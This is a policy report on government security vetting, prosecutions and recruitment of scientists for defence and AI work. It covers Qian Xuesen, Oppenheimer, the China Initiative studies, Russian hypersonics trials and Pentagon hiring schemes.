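Accounts differ on how much China's missile programme depended on Qian Xuesen. Official Chinese accounts treat him as its father. Iris Chang's biography, *Thread of the Silkworm* (1995), credits him mainly with starting and overseeing projects, and Chang found no firm proof that he had ever been a Communist in America. Other people could do much of the design work. The Soviet Union supplied missiles, drawings and advisers until 1960, and several of the leading designers, such as Ren Xinmin and Tu Shou'e, had also studied in the United States but had returned to China earlier, without any dispute over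 clearance.

Unlike the others, Qian knew from experience how a large American rocket effort worked and had the standing to persuade ministers to pay for one. China had the will and, at first, Soviet help, so it would very probably have built missiles without him, perhaps some years later. The five-year delay was meant to make his technical secrets out of date, but it did not reduce his ability to organise a programme.

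American officials never proved that Qian was a danger while he worked for them, and by excluding him they gave a rival one of the world's best rocket scientists. The Federation of American Scientists sees a similar risk in refusing research grants on security grounds. A rejected applicant still has the idea, now has a reason to seek money elsewhere, and might occasionally get it from a hostile government. This is plausible, but Qian is an extreme case, since most rejected applicants have no foreign missile programme ready to hire them.

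Screening errors may become more common as the government checks more people with fewer staff. Sternstein (2026) reports in *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors’ China ties* that the Pentagon plans to use AI to screen the academics it funds. Experts warned that the software could misread ordinary research partnerships and that the confusion could hide real espionage unless people made the final judgement.

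### The Oppenheimer hearing

After the war Oppenheimer became the government's most influential scientific adviser, and in 1949 he advised against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. In December 1953 the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the weapons laboratories, suspended his clearance. A three-man board heard evidence for about four weeks in the spring of 1954. It found him loyal but voted two to one against restoring the clearance, partly because of his attitude to the hydrogen bomb. The commission upheld the result by four to one, citing his character and associations instead. His clearance was due to expire the next day, so the commission could have let it lapse. In 2022 the energy secretary, Jennifer Granholm, cancelled the decision because the process had been unfair.

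Hundreds of scientists at Los Alamos protested when Robert Oppenheimer lost his security clearance in 1954, and many physicists shunned Edward Teller, who had testified against him. But most of the scientists the government wanted as advisers still agreed to serve. Within months, several dozen scientists and engineers were studying how to protect the country from surprise attack, on a panel led by James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. After the Soviet Union launched a satellite in 1957, President Eisenhower brought a committee of scientists into the White House. Its members included Isidor Rabi and Hans Bethe, who had both testified for Oppenheimer.

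Historians see more effect on what advisers felt able to say. Kai Bird and Martin Sherwin argue in *American Prometheus* (2005) that scientists learned they could serve the state only as experts on narrow technical questions. Zuoyue Wang's *In Sputnik's Shadow* (2008) complicates that argument by showing that the White House committee repeatedly questioned whether expensive weapons would work and supported limits on nuclear tests. Those advisers had the president's confidence, which Oppenheimer had lost.

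Neither book measures how many younger scientists chose other work. The hearing is therefore good evidence that a government can keep scientists on its advisory committees after one notorious case, but it is weak evidence about people who never applied. It also suggests that researchers who stay on military AI projects may stop reporting doubts about a weapon if officials treat those doubts as a security problem.

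### Vetting at the frontier laboratories

Until recently, researchers at frontier laboratories faced little government screening unless they did classified work. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department showed how quickly that could change when it told Anthropic that releasing two new models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person would require a licence, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone, and its own foreign employees lost access too. According to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, this was the first known export control on a particular frontier model. The government was concerned about a possible way around the safeguards on cybersecurity tasks. It lifted the controls on 30 June, but it could impose them again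 on another model.

Officials had earlier suggested barring foreign staff at American laboratories from frontier models altogether, but dropped the idea after companies objected. CSET estimated in 2023 that about 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States were born or educated abroad. Many are citizens or permanent residents, so a ban would have excluded a smaller share, but still far more researchers than any programme could replace quickly.

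So far the government has preferred offering help to imposing rules. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued a week before the letter to Anthropic, told defence and intelligence agencies to form security partnerships with "willing" companies, which may include help with vetting staff. An amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) in June proposed voluntary guidance for contractors on vetting and insider threats. Binding rules may follow for defence contractors. Section 1513 of the 2026 defence act orders a security framework for companies that supply the department with AI. But Mondaq's *CMMC for AI* notes that the section sets no deadline for putting the framework into effect and requires the department to weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI development. According to Apollo Research's *AI Security in the NDAA* (2025), Sections 1512 and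 1513 should help the department prepare for insider threats.

*Chinese Access to US Labs Draws Senate Scrutiny* (2026) reports that Senators Tom Cotton and Mike Lee have proposed a bill, the GATE Act, to further limit Chinese nationals' access to the national laboratories. The laboratories recorded more than 5,000 visits by Chinese nationals in fiscal 2025, but that count does not show how many visits involved anything sensitive.

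An arrest in October strengthened the case for vetting. According to the Justice Department's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI staff found a recorder behind a television in an executive conference room. Prosecutors charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer at the company since July 2025. CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* (2026) reports that prosecutors later alleged he had been in contact with the Saudi royal family and that a Saudi military official had bought his family's plane tickets home. No court has yet tested the charges.

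If the allegations are true, the case counts against screening by nationality. *An FBI arrest revives fears that U.S. tech companies are hiring spies* (Dwoskin, Duncan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Alfozan had studied at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, worked at Meta, lived in America for more than a decade and held a green card. Export rules would therefore have treated him as an American. OpenAI's security staff found the device about two days after someone installed it, so monitoring inside the building worked, although hiring checks apparently had not.

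AI laboratories are spending more on counterintelligence. Ma (2026) reports in *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* that Anthropic hired 33 counterintelligence staff in 2026, up from 14 the year before, and OpenAI hired 22, up from nine. Most such jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000, so Anthropic's new staff would cost roughly $7 million to $17 million a year, a small sum for a frontier laboratory. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that Anthropic says it vets staff strictly, controls access and watches for insider risks. The company also says that people using false identities keep applying for jobs and that foreign states could put pressure on employees after they join. Neither company wants to stop hiring foreigners. In April, Katrina Mulligan of OpenAI's national security team called them a "national strategic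 asset" and asked for a faster route to citizenship.

Just Security proposes graded vetting of foreign employees as an alternative to a ban. Most would need only a check of their immigration status and of government watch lists. Those who query unreleased models would also have their foreign travel, contacts and finances reviewed. The few who could copy a model's parameters or switch off its safeguards would face something close to a clearance investigation. The strictest checks would therefore apply where a spy could do the most harm, and only a small number of people would have to wait for them.

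It also carries some of the old system's risks. California law gives job applicants the right to a copy of certain background reports, and one counter-espionage specialist told senators that this can prevent companies from checking candidates for foreign influence. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* suggests that the government could keep the sensitive information and send laboratories only a recommendation. An employee would then have little chance to correct a mistake, whereas Qian and Oppenheimer knew what the government held against them and got hearings.

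## What happens to research when governments prosecute scientists?

Prosecuting scientists affects many more researchers than those charged. Colleagues who fear prosecution drop foreign partners, stop applying for government money, change subject or leave. In the United States, the best studies estimate that publications by the most exposed researchers fell by between 2 and 11 per cent, although some of the fall began before the prosecutions. Russia has imprisoned several of its leading hypersonics researchers, and their colleagues say that good students now avoid the field, but nobody has measured how many.

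### The China Initiative and its results

Jeff Sessions, then the US attorney general, launched the China Initiative in November 2018. He said the threat had spread beyond defence and intelligence targets to universities and research institutions (Thorp, 2022, *The China Initiative must end*). His successor, William Barr, accused China of trying "to enhance its economic and military strength at America's expense" (Physics World, *Survey finds a third of Chinese scientists in the US feel unwelcome*).

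The China Initiative produced 77 cases with more than 150 defendants in three years, according to an MIT Technology Review analysis cited in South China Morning Post's *At least 1,400 US-based ethnic Chinese scientists exited American institutions*. *Washington's scrutiny of Chinese and Chinese American scientists is hurting their productivity* (Lim, 2024) reports from the same analysis that nearly 90 per cent of the people charged were of Chinese heritage and only a quarter of the charges led to convictions. The conviction rate is low partly because many defendants were in China, where American courts could not try them.

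About two dozen of the defendants, or roughly one in six, were academic scientists, according to *When the geopolitical threat of China stokes bias against Asian Americans*. Physics World writes that most of the academic cases ended in acquittals or hung juries. That overstates how many went to trial, because several academics pleaded guilty and prosecutors dropped other cases.

The Justice Department closed the programme in February 2022. It cited the perception that the programme treated people of Chinese origin as disloyal, and it moved the work into a broader strategy against threats from several countries.

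### Chen, Hu and Tao

The best-known academic cases concerned undisclosed ties to China. Prosecutors did not accuse any of these three professors of spying or of stealing technology.

FBI agents arrested Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in January 2021. Prosecutors charged him with wire fraud, failing to report a foreign bank account and making a false tax statement. They said he had hidden posts with Chinese institutions when he applied for a Department of Energy grant. They dropped the case a year later, after department officials said he had not been required to disclose those posts.

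Anming Hu, a nanotechnology researcher at the University of Tennessee, went on trial in June 2021. Prosecutors accused him of concealing a post at Beijing University of Technology from NASA, which by law may not fund joint work with China. An FBI agent admitted in court that he had wrongly told the university that Hu was linked to the Chinese military. The jury could not agree, and in September the judge acquitted Hu because the evidence did not show that he meant to deceive NASA. The university, which had dismissed him, offered him his job back.

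Franklin Tao, a chemical engineer at the University of Kansas, was the first academic charged under the China Initiative. He had not told his university about a post at Fuzhou University. A jury convicted him on four counts in April 2022. The trial judge threw out the three fraud convictions for lack of evidence that his silence had cost anyone money. In July 2024 an appeals court overturned the remaining conviction because the government had not shown that the false statement on his form could have influenced a decision about a grant.

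Some prosecutions of academics succeeded. In December 2021 a jury convicted Charles Lieber, an American-born Harvard chemist, of lying about his part in China's Thousand Talents Plan and hiding the income from it. His laboratory had received Defense Department money, so the government had good reason to want the truth about his ties to China. In 2025 he took a university post in Shenzhen.

### The government's case

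Disclosure rules help an agency judge whether a professor has promised the same work to it and to a second employer. American officials also had plenty of evidence that China was stealing technology. The FBI said in early 2022 that it had about 2,000 open investigations into theft of information and technology by the Chinese government, though it did not say how many belonged to the China Initiative.

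Thorp, who edits the *Science* journals, wrote that the programme had found very little evidence, if any, of trade secrets reaching China. That is fair for the academic cases but less so for the programme as a whole. One of its defendants was Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer who tried to steal General Electric's designs for jet engine fan blades. In 2022 a judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison.

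The clearest AI case came after the programme had closed. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material about the company's AI technology into his personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) gives details from his trial. While still at Google, he negotiated to become chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and then founded another. He told potential investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. He also applied to a Shanghai government talent programme, saying he wanted to help China reach an internationally competitive level of computing power.

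Agents arrested Ding in March 2024, and in January 2026 a jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. The espionage charge requires proof that the thief meant to benefit a foreign government. In August the trial judge threw out the espionage conviction, Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported. The judge upheld the theft conviction but called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" and ruled that the evidence did not prove collusion with the Chinese government, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

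Ding is appealing (MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). In October the State Department sanctioned his company, the Chinese start-up investor MiraclePlus and three of MiraclePlus's funds and affiliates. The sanctions bar Americans from buying significant stakes in them.

Ding's case supports the view that foreign rivals can obtain valuable AI secrets through employees. But the ordinary law on trade secrets was enough to convict him, without a special programme. The trial also provides only weak evidence of what China gained, because it concerned what Ding took and what he promised investors.

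Other recent cases do not involve scientists. In March 2026, prosecutors accused three people of illegally diverting American-assembled AI servers to China (U.S. Department of Justice, *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In July, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that US agencies had not kept pace with Chinese theft (DiMolfetta, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*, 2026). They may well be right, but failing to catch people who steal from companies is a poor reason to prosecute professors over grant forms.

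### Did scientists leave because of it?

The most widely cited evidence on departures comes from *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022), which used a database of scientific papers to find people with Chinese surnames who had first published from an American institution and later gave an address abroad. Departures rose from 900 in 2010 to 2,621 in 2021, and by 75 per cent after the China Initiative began, according to figures from the published version in *Reverse Brain Drain?*, a summary by Stanford's China centre, SCCEI.

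If the 75 per cent increase was from 2018 to 2021, about 1,500 scientists left in 2018, and departures had been growing by about 6.6 per cent a year since 2010. By this rough estimate, about 1,800 would have left in 2021 had the earlier trend continued, about 800 fewer than did.

Those 800 departures cannot all be attributed to prosecutions. The pandemic began in the middle of the period and could have raised or lowered the number. China's closed borders made it harder to go home, while closed laboratories and a wave of abuse against Asian people made America less attractive. Xie and colleagues had no comparison group, such as Indian scientists in the United States, which might have shown how many people would have left anyway.

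China's attraction is even harder to rule out as a cause. The share of leavers who went to mainland China or Hong Kong rose from 48 per cent in 2010 to 67 per cent in 2021. The number going there roughly quadrupled, from about 430 to 1,750, while the number going elsewhere grew from about 470 to 860. People who were only escaping American investigators would have had less reason to favour China so strongly. In the 2022 preprint, departures to China were growing as fast before 2018 as after it. A professor who moved in 2019 would also normally have started looking for a job before the first academic was charged.

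Fear probably contributed, judging by what scientists said. Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent in the United States between December 2021 and March 2022. Of these, 35 per cent felt unwelcome, 72 per cent did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61 per cent had considered leaving. Among those with federal grants, 45 per cent wanted to avoid applying for more. Of those who wanted to avoid applying, 84 per cent feared legal liability for mistakes on forms, which is close to what prosecutors had charged Chen, Hu and Tao with.

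Sixty-seven per cent of respondents blamed government investigations for making them feel unsafe, and 65 per cent blamed anti-Asian hatred and violence. They could choose both, so the answers do not show which mattered more. There was no earlier survey to compare with, and the scientists who felt most threatened may have been the most likely to reply. Considering a move is also much easier than making one, and 89 per cent of respondents still wanted to contribute to American leadership in science.

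Researchers' avoidance of federal grants matters most for defence. Defense Department grants to universities require similar disclosure forms, and engineers and computer scientists were more likely than other researchers to avoid federal money. A professor with no moral objection to military research could therefore turn it down for fear of the paperwork.

### Fewer papers, less money and new subjects

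Later studies used a stronger design, difference-in-differences, which compares changes in a group that the tensions should have affected with changes in a similar group that they should have affected less. Anything that affects both groups equally, such as the closing of American laboratories in 2020, cancels out.

Flynn, Glennon and colleagues (2024), in *Building a Wall Around Science*, compared 45,177 ethnically Chinese researchers in the United States with similar researchers there of other ethnicities. After 2016 the ethnically Chinese researchers published 8 to 11 per cent less, relative to the others, and were 10 per cent more likely to stop publishing altogether. The 8 to 11 per cent estimate comes from a 2025 revision of the paper, and Lim reported a figure of up to 6 per cent from the first version. The data end in 2019, so the pandemic can't explain the fall.

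Prosecutions can't explain all of the decline either, because it began in 2016, two years before the China Initiative. Flynn and colleagues attribute it mainly to a sense of hostility that grew from the 2016 presidential campaign onwards. They support this with effects they found on ethnically Chinese scientists from other countries and on people with no professional ties to China, neither of whom had much reason to fear prosecution.

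They also found that Chinese students became 15 per cent less likely to enter American doctoral programmes. Those students did not enrol at Chinese universities in greater numbers, and many went to other English-speaking countries. This is better evidence than the departure counts against the idea that China was drawing researchers away, though it concerns students and not established scientists.

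*The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) examines investigations by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. From 2018 the NIH asked universities about grant holders who might have hidden foreign support. By July 2021 the known cases covered 214 scientists at 93 institutions, and 90 per cent involved China. Few became criminal cases, but some scientists lost their funding or jobs.

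Jia and colleagues compared 35,140 senior life scientists who had written papers with researchers in China and 78,086 who had worked only with partners in other foreign countries. After 2018, the scientists with Chinese co-authors published about 2 per cent fewer medical papers than the others, and citations to their papers fell by about 10 per cent. Citations could have fallen because the work was weaker or because other researchers were reluctant to cite these scientists. The decline began in 2019, before the pandemic, but the data run to 2021, when China's closed borders would also have disrupted work with Chinese partners.

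Universities known to have had a scientist under investigation were no more affected than the rest, which suggests that fear spread well beyond the people investigated. The 12 interviews that Jia and colleagues conducted also suggest this. Several scientists said they were reluctant to start projects with Chinese partners, and some had changed their subject as a result. According to *Pandora's Box*, the NIH's director, Monica Bertagnolli, later acknowledged that government actions had created "a difficult climate" for Asian American and Asian researchers.

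*Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to defence work. It compared 6,926 American scientists who had published at least three papers with Chinese colleagues with 13,685 matched scientists whose foreign partners were in other countries. From 2019 the first group received 17.5 per cent less federal funding a year than the second. By the end of 2021, 8 per cent of the first group had stopped publishing, compared with 5 per cent of the second, and the losses were concentrated in engineering, computing and the physical sciences.

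Many of those who stayed changed subject, as Chen did when he moved from semiconductors to fluid dynamics. Li and colleagues measured these shifts by how much the journals a scientist cited differed from those the scientist had cited before. Changing subject protected funding for scientists in less sensitive fields but not for those in the riskiest ones, which include nanotechnology, electronic sensors and digital hardware. A defence ministry loses some expertise when a sensor specialist moves to a safer topic, even if the specialist stays in the country.

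| Study | Groups compared | Main difference | Could the pandemic explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | None; a count of departures over time | 75% more departures after 2018 | Partly |
| Flynn and colleagues | Ethnically Chinese and other researchers in the US | 8–11% fewer papers | No, the data end in 2019 |
| Jia and colleagues | Life scientists with Chinese partners or other foreign partners | 2% fewer medical papers, 10% fewer citations | Partly, though the fall began in 2019 |
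| Li and colleagues | Scientists with Chinese partners or other foreign partners | 17.5% less federal funding | Partly |

Li and colleagues' estimate could reflect scientists who stopped applying or reviewers who turned them down, and their data can't distinguish the two. The Chinese government's science foundation paid for the study, though its design is similar to that of the other studies.

The studies differ on whether research in China also suffered. Jia and colleagues found that the most affected fields grew more slowly in both China and the United States. Flynn and colleagues found no significant drop in output among researchers in China who had relied on American science. If Flynn and colleagues are right, the tensions mostly hurt research in the United States.

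### How much of this concerns AI or defence?

Very little of this evidence is about AI. Jia and colleagues covered only the life sciences, the field with the most departures in the Xie study. The other studies covered all of science and engineering and gave no separate results for AI.

Ethnically Chinese researchers made up about one in six of the people Flynn and colleagues studied, so an 8 per cent fall in their output would reduce the whole group's output by an estimated 1 to 1.5 per cent. The Chinese share is larger in AI. If it were a quarter, the same fall would reduce total output by about 2 per cent. That is a modest loss for a year, but it could grow if fewer students arrive to replace the people who leave.

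The effect on AI companies may be quite different. These studies all rely on published papers, and a computer scientist who gives up grants to join a frontier laboratory may stop publishing while becoming more useful to the Pentagon. Flynn and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Sim and Hong, which found that highly skilled Chinese immigrants in American companies worked harder as tensions rose, possibly to protect their jobs. The Carnegie study found that most leading Chinese-origin AI researchers in the United States stayed throughout the period.

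A professor who avoids federal money can afford fewer doctoral students, and that loss would take years to affect AI companies' recruitment.

### Russia's hypersonics researchers

Russia has prosecuted scientists whose work was much closer to weapons. President Vladimir Putin has often boasted of Russia's lead in hypersonic missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can manoeuvre in flight. Some of the basic science behind them comes from the Khristianovich Institute of Theoretical and Applied Mechanics in Novosibirsk, where the security services arrested three senior researchers in less than a year.

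| Researcher | Arrested | Sentence for treason |
|---|---|---|
| Anatoly Maslov, a specialist in high-speed air flow | June 2022 | 14 years, in May 2024 |
| Alexander Shiplyuk, the institute's director | August 2022 | 15 years, in September 2024 |
| Valery Zvegintsev, founder of a laboratory on high-speed flight | April 2023 | 12½ years, in 2025 |

The courts tried the scientists in secret, so outsiders can't weigh the evidence. Investigators reportedly suspected Shiplyuk of passing secrets at a conference in China in 2017, and he said the information was already public. Zvegintsev's case reportedly grew out of an article in an Iranian journal. Vladislav Galkin, a co-author from Tomsk, received the same sentence as Zvegintsev. In 2023, courts had already sentenced two researchers at another aerospace institute, near Moscow, to 12 years each over a civilian aircraft project with European partners.

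In May 2023 the Novosibirsk institute published an open letter in defence of the three men. Their colleagues wrote that expert commissions had repeatedly checked the papers and talks in question and found no restricted information. They argued that any article or conference report could now lead to a treason charge, and that they no longer understood how to do their jobs. They also wrote that the best students were refusing to join the institute, good young employees were leaving science, and some lines of research were closing because people were afraid to work on them. The Kremlin's spokesman said that the accusations were very serious and that the security services were doing their work.

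The letter is limited evidence about recruitment. The scientists who wrote it were trying to help their friends and gave no numbers, and many young Russian scientists left in 2022 because of the war and the draft. But they had little to gain personally from criticising the security services, and they were describing their own department. Unlike the American studies, which cover scientists in general, the letter describes a field that a military depends on directly.

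Russia still makes and fires hypersonic missiles, so the arrests have had no visible effect on its existing weapons. The arrests are more likely to affect the next generation of missiles. Maslov was 77 when the court sentenced him and Zvegintsev about 80, and much of what they knew about wind tunnels and high-speed air flow was probably tacit knowledge that they would have passed on to younger colleagues.

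### A quieter crackdown in 2026

Republicans in the US House of Representatives tried to revive the China Initiative through the fiscal 2026 spending bill. *Trump’s crackdown on Chinese researchers is China Initiative 2.0, lawyers say* (Samson, 2026) reported in June that lawmakers removed the language after 82 civil rights organisations opposed it. The programme had not formally returned by then, but several lawyers argued that it had in practice.

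*‘China Initiative 2.0’* (Seth, 2026) reports that Robert Fisher, a former federal prosecutor, described a "large uptick" in investigations of researchers with links to China. Most had not led to charges. Fisher said that agents had searched some of his clients' homes and stopped others at the border. Wang Danhao, a semiconductor researcher at the University of Michigan, died in March shortly after federal officers questioned him. His death added to the alarm, though the timing does not establish a connection between the questioning and his death.

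Fisher defends people under investigation, so he would notice a rise in cases but has an interest in describing it dramatically. Another lawyer, Clay Zhu, said the authorities now preferred civil enforcement to criminal trials because it attracted less attention and worked better. The best-known recent conviction was in biology. Youhuang Xiang, a research scholar at Indiana University, pleaded guilty in April to smuggling *E. coli* DNA, and the government deported him.

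Fewer trials may not make scientists less afraid. Jia and colleagues found that most of the harm fell on people who had not been investigated, and a scientist whose investigation never reaches court cannot be publicly acquitted, as Hu was. In late 2025 Congress was also debating a bill that would have barred nearly all researchers with ties to China from federal funding, even if they had broken no rules, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Very difficult moment’ prompts flight of US scientists to China* (2025).

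The same article cites a CNN count of at least 85 scientists who left American institutions for full-time posts in China between the start of 2024 and November 2025, more than half of them in 2025. The count is far below the Xie figures because journalists counted moves they could confirm, mostly by prominent or promising researchers. The administration was also proposing to cut federal research spending by 36 per cent, which would have given scientists of any background a reason to look for work abroad.

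## Can governments buy, persuade or compel the researchers they need?

A government short of researchers can pay more, appeal to people's sense of purpose or force them to work. The United States seems able to find engineers who will serve for two years, though it has been slow to get them started. It can hire few of the people who train frontier models, because they earn several times what the law normally lets it pay. Forcing researchers to work has had mixed results. Soviet prisoners designed excellent aircraft, but the police who held them had also shot some of the country's best engineers.

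### What each employer pays

Salaries at the Department of Defense overlap with those at defence start-ups, and both are far below pay at frontier laboratories. MeriTalk reports that the department's newest software posts, in a scheme called War Force, pay $125,776 to $197,200 a year. The top figure is the 2026 ceiling on ordinary federal salaries, so managers need special authority to offer an exceptional candidate more. Anduril has advertised a software job in California at $166,000 to $220,000 and a post involving software security at $191,000 to $253,000, both with shares in the company.

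Most of the pay at the AI laboratories is in shares. OpenAI's stock-based compensation averaged $1.5 million per worker in 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal figure cited in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average* (Fore, 2026). Anthropic's share prospectus gives an average staff cost of $106,920 a month, according to *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026).

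| Employer | Amount per year | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Department (War Force) | $125,776–$197,200 | Salary on offer |
| Anduril, two software posts | $166,000–$253,000 | Base salary on offer, shares extra |
| OpenAI | $1.5 million | Average shares per employee, salary extra |
| Anthropic | $1.28 million | Average cost per employee, from one quarter of 2026 |

The laboratory averages cover all staff, and a few very large pay packages raise them. They also count shares at an estimated value that could fall. But these problems cannot account for all of a sixfold gap.

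Shares, which no ministry can give its staff, also explain much of the difference between what the government and the start-ups offer. *Anduril tender values the company at $90bn, up from $61bn in May* (Dina, 2026) describes an October offer that let Anduril staff sell $1.3 billion of shares. If an engineer's shares rose in line with the company's valuation, $200,000 worth in May had become about $295,000 by October.

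The Pentagon could afford to match Anthropic's average pay for a small group. Paying 500 engineers $1.28 million each instead of $200,000 would cost an extra $540 million a year, or 4 per cent of its $13.4 billion budget for AI and autonomy in fiscal 2026. The obstacles are the salary ceiling and the resentment of everyone still under it. The department mostly gets round the ceiling by buying from companies, which can pay their staff what they like.

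The engineers it wants to employ directly mainly adapt models and connect them to military systems, so Anduril or Palantir is more likely than Anthropic to compete for them. High pay does not guarantee that researchers will stay, either. Kabir notes that a researcher whom Meta recruited with a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion left in September after a year.

### Two-year posts and part-time officers

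The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, launched the Tech Force in December 2025 to bring early-career technologists into government for two years. It wanted 1,000 by the end of March 2026, on salaries of about $130,000 to $195,000, according to Federal News Network's *OPM seeks early-career talent for ‘Tech Force’ federal hiring initiative* (2025). On 17 November 2026, OPM's director, Scott Kupor, said about 500 had started work, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026).

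OPM seems to have had less trouble finding recruits than employing them. In May, it had hired roughly 200 people, but only 10 had started. About 60 had started by June. If the scheme keeps adding about 90 people a month, its average since then, it will reach 1,000 around May 2027, more than a year late. One official blamed the lengthy process of bringing people in. Another, Pete Waterman, who runs a federal cloud-security programme, wrote that the preference given to veterans had made hiring difficult. He was temporarily put on administrative leave for his remarks.

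War Force, announced in June 2026, is the Defense Department's branch of the Tech Force. Its engineers will work inside military units, according to OPM's announcement, *War Force to Recruit Top Engineers to Enhance American Military Technological Dominance*. It admits only US citizens who can get a Secret or Top Secret clearance. Its appeal rests more on purpose than on pay. Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, called for "patriotic forward-deployed engineers". "Forward-deployed" is the industry's term for engineers who work alongside the customer. Tucker (2026), in *Pentagon recruiting new tech talent for AI implementation*, quotes a promise of "policymaking and national-scale impact".

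Appointments last two years and can run to four, which is short for classified work. At the average speeds already given, waiting for a Top Secret clearance would take up a third of a two-year term, and waiting for a Secret clearance more than a quarter, unless the recruit had an interim clearance or unclassified work to do. At the end of the term, the recruit would leave with whatever they had learned about the unit's systems. LawAI's *US Tech Force* suggests that the government could get more from such schemes by exchanging staff with companies and letting former fellows take permanent federal jobs without competing for them again.

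The Army has also recruited older people. In June 2025 it made four technology executives part-time reserve officers in a unit called Detachment 201, including Shyam Sankar and Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officers of Palantir and Meta. Three more joined a year later, including Serkan Piantino, a co-founder of Facebook's AI research laboratory. The first four advised on munitions supply, investment in the Army's factories, and strategy for autonomous systems and defence against drones, according to the U.S. Army's *Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into Executive Innovation Corps* (2026).

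Seven part-time advisers add almost nothing to the number of researchers the Army can use. They may help it buy more sensibly, although Sankar's company holds an Army agreement worth up to $10 billion, which creates a potential conflict of interest. Faster commissioning may be more useful for ordinary specialists. The Army says it has cut the time it takes to commission a skilled civilian from more than 18 months to about six.

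### Hiring engineers while losing them

The Defense Department does not know how many AI specialists it has. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reported this, and its three recommendations were still open in September 2025. The department had planned to label AI jobs in its personnel records by September 2026 and to finish identifying its AI specialists by March 2027.

Nobody therefore knows how many of them left in 2025, when the department's civilian workforce shrank by 78,375 people, or 9.9 per cent. Inside Government Contracts' *GAO Scrutinizes DoD Civilian Workforce Cuts* (2026) gives the main causes. By the end of the year, 46,229 people had left under programmes that let them resign but stay on paid leave for some months, and 6,650 had retired early. The department also froze hiring, with exceptions, and hired about 59,500 fewer people than usual.

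The closest official figures cover technical staff in general, not just AI specialists. Defense News' *Pentagon launches ‘War Force’ campaign in push for software engineers* cites GAO data showing that the department lost 24,366 technical employees by the end of fiscal 2025, and reports that some 7,600 of its IT staff left. If War Force hired 500 engineers, it would replace about one in fifteen of those IT staff. Most of the people who left probably ran networks and help desks, so the comparison exaggerates the loss of AI skill. But an offer of several months' pay for resigning appeals most to people who can quickly find another job, and good programmers usually could.

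Hegseth said he wanted to automate routine work and move resources to where the department needed them most. Officials reported some benefits from reorganisation, but also overstretched staff. GAO found in *Civilian Workforce* (2026) that the department had no plan to learn from the cuts, and the department agreed to make one. The clearest damage was at the weapons-testing office, where Hegseth halved the staff. GAO reported that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes.

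The department also moved its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which had reported directly to the deputy secretary, into the research and engineering branch. Some analysts feared that the move would reduce its influence. Andrew Mapes, one of the office's senior officials, argued in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that it could now work much faster, though someone in his position could hardly have criticised the move in public.

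### Why students changed their minds

Students have become friendlier to defence work since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. The writer Jasmine Sun recalled in Marketplace's *More Stanford grads are finding jobs and purpose in defense tech* (2025) that Stanford activists protested against defence companies at careers fairs between 2017 and 2019. A careers fair only for defence employers began in 2024 and drew 300 students, and a campus conference on defence technology attracted about 1,000 people.

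Sun does not claim that most students have changed, and 300 is under 2 per cent of Stanford's enrolment. In *‘Better put some chips down or you’re going to miss out’* (Gordon, 2025), Megan Milam of Anduril gave a similar account of the industry. She said that her company had been the most controversial in technology six years earlier, and that she now saw "a lot of enthusiasm". Her job gives her a reason to say so, but the investment and the contracts support her account.

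Sun offers several explanations. The war in Ukraine persuaded some left-leaning students that helping a smaller country defend itself was a good cause, and China came to look like a serious rival. Venture capitalists invested heavily in defence start-ups. After years of disappointment with consumer technology, many students wanted work that felt more important than improving an advertising algorithm. Large technology companies also had fewer junior jobs. One student told Sun that she did not want a military job but had no other offer.

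The explanation matters because people convinced by the war in Ukraine would probably stay in defence when hiring elsewhere recovered, while those who merely needed a job might not. The evidence can't distinguish the two explanations, because the war and the slump in junior hiring began within about a year of each other. A weak job market does little to attract leading researchers, who never lacked offers, but it probably helps the two-year schemes, which recruit young engineers.

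### Paying scientists to stay at home

After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, Western governments paid its scientists to keep their knowledge away from hostile states. State funding for Russian science fell by 75 per cent between 1991 and 1994, and many people who knew how to make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons earned very little. The International Science and Technology Center, an intergovernmental body set up in Moscow in 1992, gave them grants for civilian research. It funded more than 2,700 projects, according to WMD Junction's *The Dying Voice of Cooperative Nonproliferation’s Greatest Advocates*.

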